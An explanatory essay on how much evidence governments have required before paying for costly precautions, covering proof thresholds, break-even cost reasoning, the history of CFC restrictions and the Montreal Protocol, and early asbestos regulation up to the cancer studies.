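# How much evidence of a hazard governments demanded before paying for costly precautions

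## What counts as evidence, a costly precaution and a threshold

Governments often have to decide whether to pay for protection against a hazard before anyone can say how much harm it will do. A hazard is anything that could cause harm, whether or not it has done so yet, such as a chemical, a cattle disease, an enemy's weapons programme or a software fault. Some governments have spent heavily on hazards that had hurt nobody, while others waited decades as people died of a material whose dangers doctors had described long before. Officials and researchers now disagree about how much evidence should come before binding rules on artificial intelligence, and seven earlier cases offer some guide to what has moved governments to act.

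A costly precaution here means a measure against a hazard that requires large public spending or imposes large costs on an industry or the public. The term covers a ban on a profitable product but not an advisory leaflet. The evidence threshold for such a measure is the kind and strength of evidence that a government had when it adopted the measure, and without which it had declined to act. Governments seldom write their thresholds down, so historians have to infer them from what governments did. The threshold lies somewhere between the evidence a government had when it last refused to act and the evidence it had when it acted, and this range is wide when years separate the two. If a government acted when first asked, historians can infer only that its threshold was no higher than the evidence it had.

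### Kinds of evidence

A theory can provide evidence of a hazard before any harm occurs. In 1974 scientists proposed a mechanism by which chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators) could destroy ozone in the upper atmosphere. Until then, according to the European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* (2001), a review of hazards since 1896, scientists had not appreciated that an ozone hole was possible. Laboratory experiments are another early source. Devra Davis writes in *The "Shotgun Wedding" of Science and Law* (1985) that toxicologists get a fairly precise curve relating dose to effect by dosing mice and rats, but then have to guess how far the curve holds for people. Theory and experiment together supply mechanism evidence, which is evidence of how a harm would come about.

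Statistics on people avoid the guesswork of extrapolating from other species, but epidemiologists study people who have already been exposed, and can rarely establish what dose each group received. Justice Stevens (1980), in the US Supreme Court opinion *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, recounts a Dow Chemical study of 594 workers exposed to benzene, an ingredient of petrol and many solvents. Three had died of leukaemia, when 0.2 deaths were expected by chance. The three had apparently never breathed more than 2 to 9 parts of benzene per million parts of air (ppm). Yet the researchers declined to call this proof, because the three had probably been exposed to other carcinogens and because there were no leukaemia deaths among workers with far heavier benzene exposure.

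Observed harm means deaths, illness or damage that have already happened and that investigators attribute to the hazard. According to the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* (2013), between four and seven cases were enough to bring prompt regulation for the pregnancy drug diethylstilboestrol, the plastics ingredient vinyl chloride and the pesticide DBCP. Two of the three caused very rare cancers. A few cases of a very rare disease are hard to attribute to chance, while thousands of additional cases of a common disease can go unnoticed.

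Expert judgement fills the gaps between these, but it is less reliable when the experts disagree. When the US Department of Labor set limits on asbestos dust in the early 1970s, one doctor it consulted saw no evidence that asbestos in itself caused cancer, while another thought any concentration above two fibres per millilitre was unjustifiable. According to Davis, the judge who reviewed the limits concluded that the department had made a policy choice as much as a finding of fact.

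Intelligence about an adversary is an unusual kind of evidence because the adversary can observe a precaution and adapt to it. Stewart and Mueller (2013), in *Terrorism Risks and Cost-Benefit Analysis of Aviation Security*, note that statistical forecasts of attacks rely so heavily on expert judgement and game theory that they can remain highly uncertain. Officials still act on such intelligence, and the European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* to its 2001 review cite military intelligence as a field that has long practised precaution because mistakes there can be catastrophic.

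Any of these kinds of evidence can reach an official through a demonstration, which is a test, trial or incident that shows what a hazard can do. A demonstration may change a minister's beliefs even if specialists learn little from it.

### Levels of proof

A level of proof is how sure an official must be before acting. The European Environment Agency divides these levels into five bands, with percentages it adapted from the UN's climate panel.

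| Strength of evidence | Band | Usual wording | Example of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 90–99% | Beyond all reasonable doubt | Most criminal law |
| Strong | 65–90% | Sufficient scientific evidence | Trade restrictions on health grounds under World Trade Organization rules |
| Moderate | 33–65% | Balance of probabilities; reasonable grounds for concern | Much civil law; European Commission policy on precaution |
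| Weak | 10–33% | Scientific suspicion of risk | Swedish regulators restricting a chemical under a 1973 law |
| Very weak | 1–10% | Low risk | Household fire insurance |

The percentages are illustrations, and they mix two quantities. A criminal court judges how likely it is that a claim is true, while a householder buying fire insurance judges how likely a fire is, and may be quite certain that the chance is small. The difference matters below because an official can have strong evidence of a small risk or weak evidence of an enormous one.

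The Swedish law also appears at the top of the agency's scale. Regulators needed only a scientific suspicion to restrict a substance, but to clear it, the manufacturer had to prove its safety beyond reasonable doubt. Who carries the burden of proof can therefore matter as much as how strong the proof must be.

It makes sense to require different levels of evidence for different precautions. The British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, whom the agency quotes, argued in 1965 that slight evidence should be enough to restrict a drug for morning sickness, since little harm follows if the suspicion is wrong. He wanted fair evidence before changing an oil in a workplace, and very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or burn a fuel they dislike. On this view, the required proof rises with the consequences of a false alarm, meaning a precaution against a hazard that would not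 have caused the feared harm. The opposite mistake is a missed alarm, a failure to act on a real hazard. Scientific convention guards mainly against the statistical equivalent of a false alarm. Toxicologists commonly accept a finding only if chance would produce it less than one time in twenty. Small studies held to that standard miss many real effects, so an official who takes "no significant effect" to mean "safe" has misread them.

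Governments also cannot demand proof of a hazard that nobody has thought of. The European Environment Agency separates three states of knowledge. Under risk, officials know the possible outcomes and can assign them probabilities. Under uncertainty, they know the possible outcomes but have no sound basis for the probabilities, as with antibiotics in animal feed, which might breed resistant infections in people. Under ignorance, nobody has thought of the outcome, as with CFCs before 1974. For such hazards, the agency recommends using warning signs that do not depend on a theory of harm, such as a chemical's persistence in the environment. It adds that ignorance is sometimes local, meaning that the knowledge exists but has not reached the people who decide.

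### How law fixes a level

The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) allows action when a preliminary scientific evaluation gives "reasonable grounds for concern" but the evidence is still insufficient or inconclusive. Someone must first have identified a potentially dangerous effect. The conditions on any measure include proportionality, an examination of costs and benefits, and review as the science develops. The Commission also accepted that doing nothing may be the right response, and called the choice of an acceptable risk a political responsibility. It did not specify how strong the grounds for concern must be. The environment agency, not the Commission, placed them in the 33–65% band.

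American workplace law eventually set a stricter requirement. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the permitted level of benzene in workplace air from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. It had ample evidence of leukaemia at high exposures but very little at 10 ppm or below. It relied on a general policy of assuming that a carcinogen has no safe level unless industry proves one, and then setting the limit as low as industry can bear. OSHA estimated that reducing the exposure of about 35,000 workers would cost $266 million in equipment, at least $187 million in first-year running costs and $34 million a year afterwards. An industry witness calculated that the change would prevent at most two cancer deaths every six years. On that estimate, which OSHA rejected, the first six years would have cost over $300 million for each death avoided, although the equipment would have lasted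 longer than that.

The Supreme Court ruled against OSHA by five votes to four. Stevens read the statute as requiring the agency to find a "significant risk" before it issued a standard, and to show that such a risk was "at least more likely than not". He wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour might well be. His test separates two quantities that the table combines, the agency's confidence that a risk exists and the size of that risk. The agency must be more than 50% confident, but the risk itself can be one in a thousand.

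OSHA had protested that any such burden would force it to wait for deaths. Stevens replied that the test was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that the agency could lean towards overprotection so long as reputable scientists supported its assumptions. Only two other justices joined that part of the opinion. The European Environment Agency disagreed, calling the ruling an anti-precautionary straitjacket that required layer upon layer of extra information. Later practice gives the critics some support. According to a U.S. Department of Justice brief, medical experts agreed that dust in cottonseed oil mills was biologically active and unanimously recommended medical surveillance of the workers. The Secretary of Labor still found, in 1985, too little evidence of a significant risk that lower limits would reduce. Courts could be even stricter, as in the 1991 ruling that threw out most of the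 US ban on asbestos.

### The break-even formula

Suppose a precaution costs C. Without it, there is a probability p of a loss D, counting deaths as well as damage, and the precaution removes a fraction r of that probability. The expected saving is p × r × D, so the precaution pays when

p > C / (rD).

A programme that costs $5 billion and would halve the chance of a $500 billion disaster has a threshold of C / (rD) = 5 / (0.5 × 500) = 0.02, so it is worth its cost if the chance of disaster without it is above 2%. If the programme cut that chance by only a tenth, the threshold would be 10%. The cost and the probability must cover the same period, so an annual cost should be compared with an annual probability.

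The method is attractive because nobody has to know p in advance. Stewart and Mueller applied it to measures against a repeat of the hijackings of 11 September 2001. Extra barriers in front of cockpit doors, at $13.5 million a year, would pay for themselves if there were one otherwise successful attack every 200 years. Air marshals, at $1.2 billion a year, would need more than two such attacks every year. An official who cannot estimate the threat to within a factor of ten can still see which purchase is easier to defend. The method helps less when D, the possible loss, is very large, because the break-even probability shrinks towards zero and people must then argue about whether anyone can tell a chance of one in ten thousand from no chance at all.

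The formula also omits timing. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that when a decision is irreversible, waiting for information has a value of its own. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Regulatory real options* urges regulators to use this result. If p is 3% in the example above, acting at once yields an expected net gain of $2.5 billion. If a year of research would settle whether the disaster is coming, and the disaster cannot strike during that year, a government that waits would spend the $5 billion only in the 3% of cases that call for it, for an expected gain of about $7.35 billion. Waiting is then better, even though p is above break-even. But if more than about two thirds of the danger falls within the year of research, acting at once is better.

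The risk of irreversible harm can therefore weaken the case for delaying irreversible spending. Draft US guidance from 2023, quoted in the Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Real Options Analysis Could Help Improve Regulatory Decisions*, warned that delay may be especially costly when a rule protects against irreversible harm. The formula counts such harm only if the analyst has been able to include it in D.

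A total cost figure also leaves out who pays. A billion dollars counts the same whether taxpayers share it or one industry bears it, though an industry that must pay it all has a strong reason to fight the precaution. The benzene rule would have cost rubber manufacturers $1,390 for each worker it protected and some oil refiners $82,000. US agencies have had to assess the costs and benefits of major rules for decades, but Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, observes that they often leave out any account of who gains and who loses.

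### Five questions, and what they cannot settle

In 2001 the European Environment Agency asked its case-study authors when the first credible warning came, what the authorities then did, what action or inaction cost, and what lessons followed. The authors found the question about cost the hardest. Five questions adapted from these apply to each case below:

1. When did the first credible warning come?
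2. When did the first costly action come?
3. What new evidence arrived in between?
4. What did the action cost, and who paid?
5. Had anyone already observed harm?

The answers come from a biased sample. People remember hazards that killed, or that governments famously averted. A warning that officials ignored, and that came to nothing, is mostly forgotten, so a collection of well-known cases will make early warnings look more reliable than they are. The agency's own collection is also slanted, since by its count only five of the 34 case studies in its two volumes describe precautionary action. These seven cases can show what kinds of evidence have been enough, and in what circumstances, but not how often warnings prove right.

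Hindsight also distorts the dates. Some health experts suggested as early as 1928 that benzene at work might cause leukaemia. The US government's occupational health institute still called this a "distinct possibility" in 1974, and called the proof "conclusive" two years later. Anyone who now knows that benzene causes leukaemia will count the delay from 1928, but an official that year could not tell this suspicion from others that later faded. Even the agency dated knowledge of the risks of asbestos, including cancer, to 1965 in its 2001 list, then moved the date to 1930 in 2013.

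The hardest problem is that evidence is never the only thing that changes between a refusal and a decision to act. Governments fall, substitutes get cheaper, and newspapers take up the story. New evidence that arrives shortly before a decision may have caused it, or may have given ministers a respectable reason to do what they already wanted. Comparing two countries that had the same evidence is a better check than timing alone. In the mid-1970s, American and British officials had the same research on scrapie, a fatal brain disease of sheep, and its possible link to a human disease. The US Department of Agriculture decided that meat from affected animals should stay out of human and animal food, and the British agriculture ministry did not.

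## Ozone-depleting chemicals

Governments restricted CFCs twice, on very different evidence. In 1977 the United States banned them from most spray cans because of a calculation that they would destroy ozone, though nobody had yet measured any loss. In March 1985, governments negotiating a treaty failed to agree on any limits. In 1987 they agreed in Montreal to halve CFC use, after scientists had found a deep seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica but before they had shown what caused it. The failure in 1985 helps narrow down how much evidence governments required.

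### How a harmless gas could destroy ozone

Refrigerator makers valued CFCs for their stability. Unlike earlier refrigerants such as ammonia and sulphur dioxide, CFCs were neither toxic nor flammable. The American company DuPont began making them in 1930. Sales grew fastest after the Second World War, when manufacturers put them in spray cans, and by 1970 users were releasing about 500,000 tonnes a year of the two main types, CFC-11 and CFC-12. In the ozone chapter of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), the British atmospheric scientist Joe Farman doubts that a risk assessment in 1965 would have raised any alarm, because the assessors would have noted that the gases were inert and barely toxic, and that thirty years of releases had done no apparent harm.

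Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms in each molecule. About 90% of it lies in the stratosphere, more than 10 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet light that would otherwise cause more skin cancer and cataracts. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued in the journal *Nature* that CFCs would reach the stratosphere and destroy ozone there. The process they described has four steps:

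1. CFCs do not break down in the lower atmosphere, so over the years they mix through it and drift up into the stratosphere.
2. Strong ultraviolet light there splits a chlorine atom (Cl) off the CFC molecule.
3. The chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from ozone: Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide (ClO) meets a free oxygen atom and releases the chlorine: ClO + O → Cl + O₂.

Together, steps 3 and 4 turn an ozone molecule and an oxygen atom into two molecules of ordinary oxygen and leave the chlorine atom free to repeat the cycle. One chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules before another reaction binds it. Without this cycle, the idea would have been easy to dismiss, because there is at least 10,000 times more ozone than CFCs at the altitudes concerned.

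The argument rested partly on measurements. Laboratory experiments in 1907 and 1934 had shown that chlorine makes ozone decompose in light, though they seem to have had no influence on researchers in the 1960s. In 1973 James Lovelock and colleagues reported finding CFCs all over the world, in amounts which implied that nearly everything ever released was still in the air. Researchers calculated the rest, including how much chlorine the gases would release in the stratosphere, how much ozone it would destroy and how much more ultraviolet light would reach the ground. According to Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, scientists at the time expected noticeable ozone losses only in the middle of the twenty-first century, if emissions continued.

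Waiting for those losses before acting was also risky because the gases are stable. If all releases stop, the fraction of a gas left after t years is e^(−t/τ), where τ is its atmospheric lifetime. Methyl chloroform, a solvent that also destroys ozone, has a lifetime of about 5 years, so only 2% of it remains after 20 years. CFC-12 has a lifetime of about 100 years, so 37% of it remains after a century, and the damage would last for generations after governments acted.

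### The spray-can ban

Later in 1974 Rowland and Molina called for a ban on CFCs in products such as deodorant and hair spray. The ozone layer was already a public issue in the United States, where campaigners had feared that exhaust from supersonic airliners would damage it. Andersen, Rockström and colleagues report in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* that boycotts in North America and Scandinavia were so successful that manufacturers were using replacements before any ban. US regulations followed in 1977, and by 1978 North American sprays no longer contained CFCs, except for essential uses such as medicines. Canada, Norway and Sweden took similar action.

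The US Clean Air Act of 1977 explicitly required "no conclusive proof" of harm, only "a reasonable expectation" of it. This standard is close to the European Commission's later test of reasonable grounds for concern. Farman considers the restrictions of this period the only clear use of precaution in the history of ozone policy.

Sprays accounted for about 58% of CFC sales in 1976, so producers lost a large market, but consumers lost very little because other propellants worked as well at a competitive price. The US government did not restrict CFCs in refrigeration, air conditioning or insulating foam, although a molecule of CFC-12 does the same damage whether it comes from a hair spray or a refrigerator. On the same evidence, it accepted a cheap restriction and did not attempt the more expensive ones, which is broadly consistent with Bradford Hill's rule.

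How much the bans achieved is uncertain. Andersen and colleagues show that emissions grew steadily until 1975 and then stayed level until 1984, and they credit the boycott with stopping the growth. Farman's chapter for the European Environment Agency points instead to the slump in trade after the oil crisis, because releases fell sharply a few years before the official measures took effect. The boycott also came before the bans, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right. According to both accounts, producers made up for the lost spray market by selling more CFCs for other uses, such as blowing foam and making electronics.

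### Smaller forecasts and a stalled treaty

By the early 1980s modellers were predicting only small long-term losses of ozone, and measurements showed no significant trend, so governments that had not yet acted had less reason to start. In 1980 the European Community agreed to freeze its capacity to make CFC-11 and CFC-12 and to cut their use in sprays by at least 30% from 1976 levels. But most European plants were running well below capacity, so the freeze still allowed them to produce more.

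Treaty negotiations began in 1981 under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP). The United States wanted controls on particular uses of CFCs, and the Europeans wanted a cap on production capacity. Each side proposed the option that would cost it least, since American firms had already stopped using CFCs in most sprays and European firms had spare capacity. The Vienna Convention of March 1985 left the dispute unresolved. Governments promised to cooperate on research, exchange information on production, and adopt controls only if the evidence justified them. They also authorised UNEP to start talks on a protocol, which they hoped to sign in 1987. The United States was no longer willing to act alone, and argued that its share of world production of the two gases had already fallen from 46% in 1974 to 28% in 1985.

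By the time of the Vienna negotiations, governments had a plausible mechanism for ozone loss, supported by laboratory chemistry and by measurements of CFCs in the air. But the predicted loss was small, and nobody had reported seeing it. This evidence was enough for a few countries to give up CFC sprays, but governments needed more before they would agree to binding international limits on CFCs.

### The hole over Antarctica

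Two months after the Vienna Convention, Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin published ozone measurements from Halley, a British research station in Antarctica with a continuous record since the late 1950s. Springtime ozone there had fallen sharply since the late 1970s, and in October 1983 it dropped below 200 Dobson units for the first time. At that level, all the ozone above Halley would have formed a layer less than 2 millimetres thick at standard temperature and pressure.

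The ozone loss at Halley was far larger than anyone had forecast. Atmospheric scientists had expected the first losses 30 to 50 kilometres above the tropics, and thought that any change in the lower stratosphere near the poles would be very slow. The modellers whose estimates had reassured governments in the early 1980s had left out the process that caused most of the loss.

NASA's satellite team had seen the low values too. Gavin (2017) recounts in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?* that the team's software flagged any reading below 180 Dobson units as suspect, and that in 1984 its members noticed a surge in flagged readings for October 1983. They checked these against readings from an instrument at the South Pole, which showed about 300 units and cast doubt on the satellite data. The South Pole group had read the wrong channels on its instrument but did not report the error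 until 1986. By December 1984 the NASA team was confident enough to submit a summary for a conference the following August, but Farman's group published first. Japanese scientists had also presented unusually low readings from Antarctica in 1984. Several groups therefore had some of the evidence while the negotiators in Vienna were still working without it.

The cause of the loss was still in dispute. Farman's group blamed chlorine and plotted the fall in ozone against the rise in CFCs, but a correlation over a few years did not prove that one caused the other. Other scientists suggested that ozone-poor air was welling up from below, or that the solar cycle was responsible. The answer mattered for policy because limits on CFCs would not stop the loss if winds or the sun were causing it.

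In 1986 Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed that reactions on stratospheric clouds were the missing chemistry. The clouds form in the extreme cold of the polar winter, and reactions on their particles convert inactive chlorine compounds into forms that sunlight breaks apart in spring. An American expedition to Antarctica that year found much evidence for a chemical cause. In 1987 NASA flew aircraft from Punta Arenas in Chile into the hole. Instruments on board showed that chlorine monoxide, the ClO in Molina and Rowland's cycle, rose steeply where ozone fell. Gavin calls these results definitive evidence for the chlorine explanation.

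### Whether the hole produced the Montreal Protocol

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, shortly before the aircraft scientists announced their findings. It required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the century and gave developing countries ten more years.

People who were involved disagree about how much the ozone hole mattered. Richard Benedick, the chief US negotiator, later described the treaty as an application of the precautionary principle. In the chapter for the European Environment Agency, Farman argues that serious negotiations began only after severe depletion had occurred, and that the timing of the signing makes sense only as an attempt to act before the expected news from Antarctica arrived. Neither was a neutral witness, since Benedick had negotiated the treaty and Farman had helped to discover the hole.

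The negotiators must have known about the ozone hole, because American newspapers had been reporting on it since 1985, but they could not have relied on proof that CFCs caused it, because the decisive measurements were not yet public. The talks did not depend on the hole's discovery, since governments had approved them, with a target date, two months before Farman's group published. The terms also suggest that the negotiators treated the hole cautiously. A plan to halve CFC use over more than a decade fits the older forecasts of gradual loss better than a severe loss already under way, although Farman blames the weak terms on the negotiators' habit of settling for whatever everyone would accept.

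Governments that had been deadlocked since 1981, however, agreed on binding limits within two and a half years of learning about the hole. Willi and colleagues credit the agreement to both the hole and a three-volume scientific assessment that the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) published in 1985. During the same period, CFC emissions were also rising fast again after staying level for a decade. Governments clearly did not wait for proof of what caused the hole, but it is still unclear whether they would have signed if the hole had not been discovered.

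### From half to all

The rules became much tougher as the evidence grew stronger. In March 1988 an international review, the Ozone Trends Panel, concluded that ozone was declining over the populated latitudes of the northern hemisphere as well as over Antarctica. DuPont announced later that month that it would stop making CFCs. A year later, ministers meeting in Brussels accepted the need for a complete phase-out. Farman (1990), in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric Ozone*, welcomed the decision but thought it owed more to "good fortune" than to "good judgement". The parties to the Protocol added a phase-out to the treaty in London in 1990.

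The original Protocol would not have been enough to repair the ozone layer. Scientists measure the combined threat from different chemicals as "equivalent chlorine", in which each bromine atom counts as 58 chlorine atoms because it destroys ozone that much more effectively. By convention, they treat 2.5 parts per billion, a level the atmosphere first reached in the late 1970s, as the point at which damage becomes significant. According to the European Environment Agency, neither the 1987 treaty nor the amendments of 1990 and 1992 guaranteed that the atmosphere would ever return to that level. The changes agreed in 1995 put it on course to do so. The treaty worked because governments kept revising it. In 1990 they had agreed to hold full reviews every two years instead of every four.

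The London meeting also created a fund through which richer countries help poorer ones give up ozone-depleting chemicals. By the end of 1999 the fund had paid out more than $1 billion. That year it approved $150 million to end all CFC production in China within ten years and $82 million to end it in India. In November 2026, according to the treaty's Ozone Secretariat, governments agreed on a budget of $695 million for 2027 to 2029, including $335 million carried over from earlier years.

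### What the skin cancer projections were worth

Most of the expected benefit of these measures is prevented illness. Willi and colleagues cite later modelling in which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) estimated that full implementation of the Protocol would prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer in the United States, about 1.6 million deaths from it, and more than 45 million cataracts. The EPA valued these health benefits at about $4.2 trillion from 1990 to 2165, or about $2.6 million for each death avoided. US agencies commonly value preventing a death at more than that, so the skin cancer deaths alone could account for nearly all of the total, depending on how heavily the EPA discounted later deaths.

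Nobody could have checked such a projection when governments signed the Protocol. The modellers had to estimate what emissions would be without a treaty, how much ozone those emissions would destroy, how much extra ultraviolet light would reach the ground, and how many cancers it would cause in people mostly not yet born. Skin cancer typically appears 30 to 40 years after exposure, and rates were already rising for other reasons. The value of the benefits also depends heavily on the discount rate. At 3% a year, a dollar of benefit a century away counts as about five cents today.

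Even so, large errors would not change the conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that the phase-out cost the United States $100 billion and prevented the whole $4.2 trillion loss. The break-even probability would be 100 / 4,200, or about 2.4%. If the EPA had overstated the benefit tenfold, the phase-out would still have been worthwhile at any probability above about 24%.

Willi and colleagues know of no credible cost-benefit analysis from the 1970s of phasing out CFCs. Nobody could estimate the cost then because nobody knew what would replace the chemicals. They write that the cost turned out to be so small that few consumers noticed the change.

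### Substitutes and DuPont's interests

Another possible explanation is that governments acted when action became cheap, and that evidence played a smaller part. On this view, DuPont stopped resisting once it saw that it could sell the replacements. The spray-can ban fits this explanation well, as does the treaty's treatment of the replacements. Thirteen groups of companies made about 75% of the world's CFCs, and Farman reports that they were content to close old plants if the treaty gave them time to profit from hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do much less damage to ozone, and hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do none but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 1990, negotiators subjected HCFCs to guidelines but set no date for ending their use. American producers also had a commercial reason to prefer a treaty to another national ban, since a treaty would bind their European competitors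 too.

Substitutes were available for years before most governments acted. HCFC-22 was already in production in the 1970s. Chemists developed and tested HFC-134a, a replacement for CFC-12, in the same decade, but nobody made it commercially until after the Montreal Protocol. Willi and colleagues modelled what would have happened if the world had used mid-1970s technology from 1975 onwards. In their scenario, manufacturers cut CFCs in sprays by 97% and halved their use in some insulating foams, while better maintenance reduced the remaining demand by a quarter. Under those conditions, the model showed that the ozone hole would have been smaller and the ozone layer would have recovered sooner.

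The prospect of limits led companies to develop other substitutes quickly. In January 1988, after a year of research in anticipation of the treaty, AT&T and Bell Laboratories announced a plant-based cleaning fluid that could replace half of all use of the common solvent CFC-113 within a year.

DuPont's public position also shifted with the evidence, though slowly. In June 1975 it promised in a full-page *New York Times* advertisement to stop production if "reputable evidence" showed that some of its products endangered health by depleting ozone. Until 1986 it denied that such evidence existed. That September, after the discovery of the ozone hole, it told its customers that it accepted the need for some controls, and it decided to stop making CFCs altogether just after the Ozone Trends Panel reported. If the availability of substitutes had been the main influence, DuPont could have acted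 much earlier.

The company's interests still mattered. It had made a public promise that was becoming awkward to ignore, and once limits looked likely, it could gain by helping to shape them. Most plausibly, the evidence made limits likely, and the prospect of limits created a market for substitutes. Cheap substitutes then made it easier for governments to go further. This would also explain why the evidence of 1974 was enough for governments to restrict the chemicals in spray cans but not in refrigerators.

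### Recovery

The Ozone Secretariat says countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports the 2022 international assessment's estimate that, if current policies continue, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. Relative to the level before the hole appeared, ozone-depleting substances above Antarctica have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000. Scientists have completed the executive summary of the next assessment, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), and plan to release the full report at the end of the year.

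The size of the hole in any one year is a poor guide to this trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992, according to WMO (2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring because an unusually strong ring of polar winds enclosed a larger area of very cold air. The 2026 hole averaged 9.6 million square miles at the height of the season, and would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if chlorine and bromine had still been at their 2000 levels, according to NOAA (2026), the US atmospheric agency.

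The Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, on the assumption that only about 0.5% escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) find that emissions from this use are delaying the ozone layer's recovery (*Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*). Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that these emissions and space debris together could delay full recovery by up to a decade.

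### The five questions

1. **When did the first credible warning come?** In June 1974, when Molina and Rowland published their theory. The laboratory results of 1907 and 1934 were hints that nobody had connected with CFCs.
2. **When did the first costly action come?** In 1977, when the United States banned CFCs from most sprays, at a cost to producers but very little to consumers. The first binding international limits, which also covered uses that were harder to replace, came in September 1987.
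3. **What new evidence arrived in between?** Nobody had measured a loss of ozone before the spray-can ban. Between the ban and the Protocol, scientists discovered the Antarctic hole and gathered strong but incomplete evidence that chlorine caused it. The decisive aircraft results came out after the signing and before the agreement on a full phase-out.
4. **What did the action cost, and who paid?** CFC producers lost their markets, though many recovered sales through replacements, and the manufacturers that used CFCs had to change their products. Taxpayers in richer countries provided more than $1 billion for poorer countries by 1999.
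5. **Had anyone already observed harm?** By 1987 scientists had observed severe damage to the ozone layer, but nobody had attributed a single human illness to it.

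## Asbestos

Unlike with CFCs, people were already ill from asbestos before governments restricted it. A British factory inspector described damaged lungs among asbestos workers in 1898, yet Britain did not adopt a full ban until 1998, when asbestos was killing roughly 3,000 people a year there. In the United States, a federal court overturned most of a ban in 1991, although it did not doubt that asbestos causes fatal disease.

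Asbestos is a group of minerals whose fibres resist fire and most solvents. Manufacturers used three kinds, chrysotile (white), crocidolite (blue) and amosite (brown), in insulation, cement, pipes and brakes. Inhaled fibres can cause asbestosis (scarring of the lungs), lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that usually kills within a year of diagnosis.

### From the first warning to the 1931 rules

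Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, listed asbestos work in 1898 among four dusty trades with an "easily demonstrated danger" to health. Doctors had already attributed lung injuries to the work, and a government medical inspector who examined the dust under a microscope saw jagged, glass-like particles. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the European Environment Agency's 2001 review, write that officials ignored Deane's report and two similar ones from 1909 and 1910 without refuting them. Deane had written that only reliable death rates would be convincing, and that inspectors had neither the time nor the opportunity to compile them.

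In 1899 Montague Murray, a London hospital doctor, saw a 33-year-old man who had worked with asbestos for fourteen years. The man said that ten people had been working in the carding room when he started, and that he was the only one still alive. Murray described the case in 1906 to a government inquiry into compensation for industrial diseases. He added that he had only the man's word for the deaths, and that factories were now said to take considerable trouble to control dust. The inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. Nobody checked the man's story or examined the workers still at the factory, although either step would have cost little. Also in 1906, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women in asbestos textile work.

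Experiments on rats in 1911 strengthened the suspicion that asbestos dust was harmful enough for the Factory Department to press for exhaust ventilation in the dustiest processes. The department looked again in 1912 and 1917 and found too little evidence to go further. But by 1918, insurers in the United States and Canada were declining to cover asbestos workers. An insurer that wrongly turns a customer away loses only the premiums, so it can reasonably act on weaker evidence than a government that must impose costs on a whole industry.

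The British government ordered a proper study only after doctors had published a series of cases. The first was that of Nellie Kershaw, a Rochdale asbestos worker who died in 1924 and whose doctor said he saw ten to twelve such patients a year. Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, and Charles Price, an engineer, then examined 363 asbestos textile workers and reported in 1930. About a quarter had asbestosis. None of those with less than four years in the trade had it, but most of those with twenty years or more did. Gee and Greenberg put the share in this last group at 66%, Ozonoff at 80%, and *A Practical Guide to Asbestos Claims* (Owen and McAloon, 2020) at "up to 80%". On any of these figures, the disease became much more common with longer exposure, which is hard to explain unless the dust was causing it.

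In 1931 the government introduced the world's first rules on asbestos dust, with medical checks and compensation. They applied to parts of manufacturing and left out the people who cut, fitted and removed the finished products. Enforcement was weak, with only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968.

The historian Peter Bartrip argues in *Too Little, Too Late* that critics of the Home Office in this period have relied on hindsight. That is a fair defence of the 1906 inquiry, which had heard about one patient and an unverified story. The decades of weak enforcement after 1931 are much harder to defend, because by then the government had its own inspectors' figures.

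### The cancer studies

Doctors began to report lung cancer in people with asbestosis in the 1930s. According to *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer*, German researchers also produced lung tumours in mice with inhaled chrysotile, and in 1943 the German government began compensating workers who had both diseases. The decisive British study began in 1953, when the asbestos company Turner Brothers, which ran the Rochdale factory, asked the epidemiologist Richard Doll to examine its workers' deaths. Doll followed 113 men who had worked in the dusty areas for at least 20 years. Of these, 39 died, compared with the 15.4 expected from national rates for men. Lung cancer caused 11 of the deaths, compared with an expected 0.8. At national rates, 11 or more lung cancer deaths would occur by chance in about one in a billion such studies.

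Turner's directors tried to suppress the results, but Doll published them in 1955. The government did not accept lung cancer from asbestos as a compensable disease for another thirty years, and then only in people who also had asbestosis. Smoking was part of the reason, because as smoking-related lung cancer became common, it was harder to say what had caused any one worker's tumour. Later research found that asbestos alone multiplied the risk of lung cancer by about five, smoking alone by about ten, and the two together by more than fifty.

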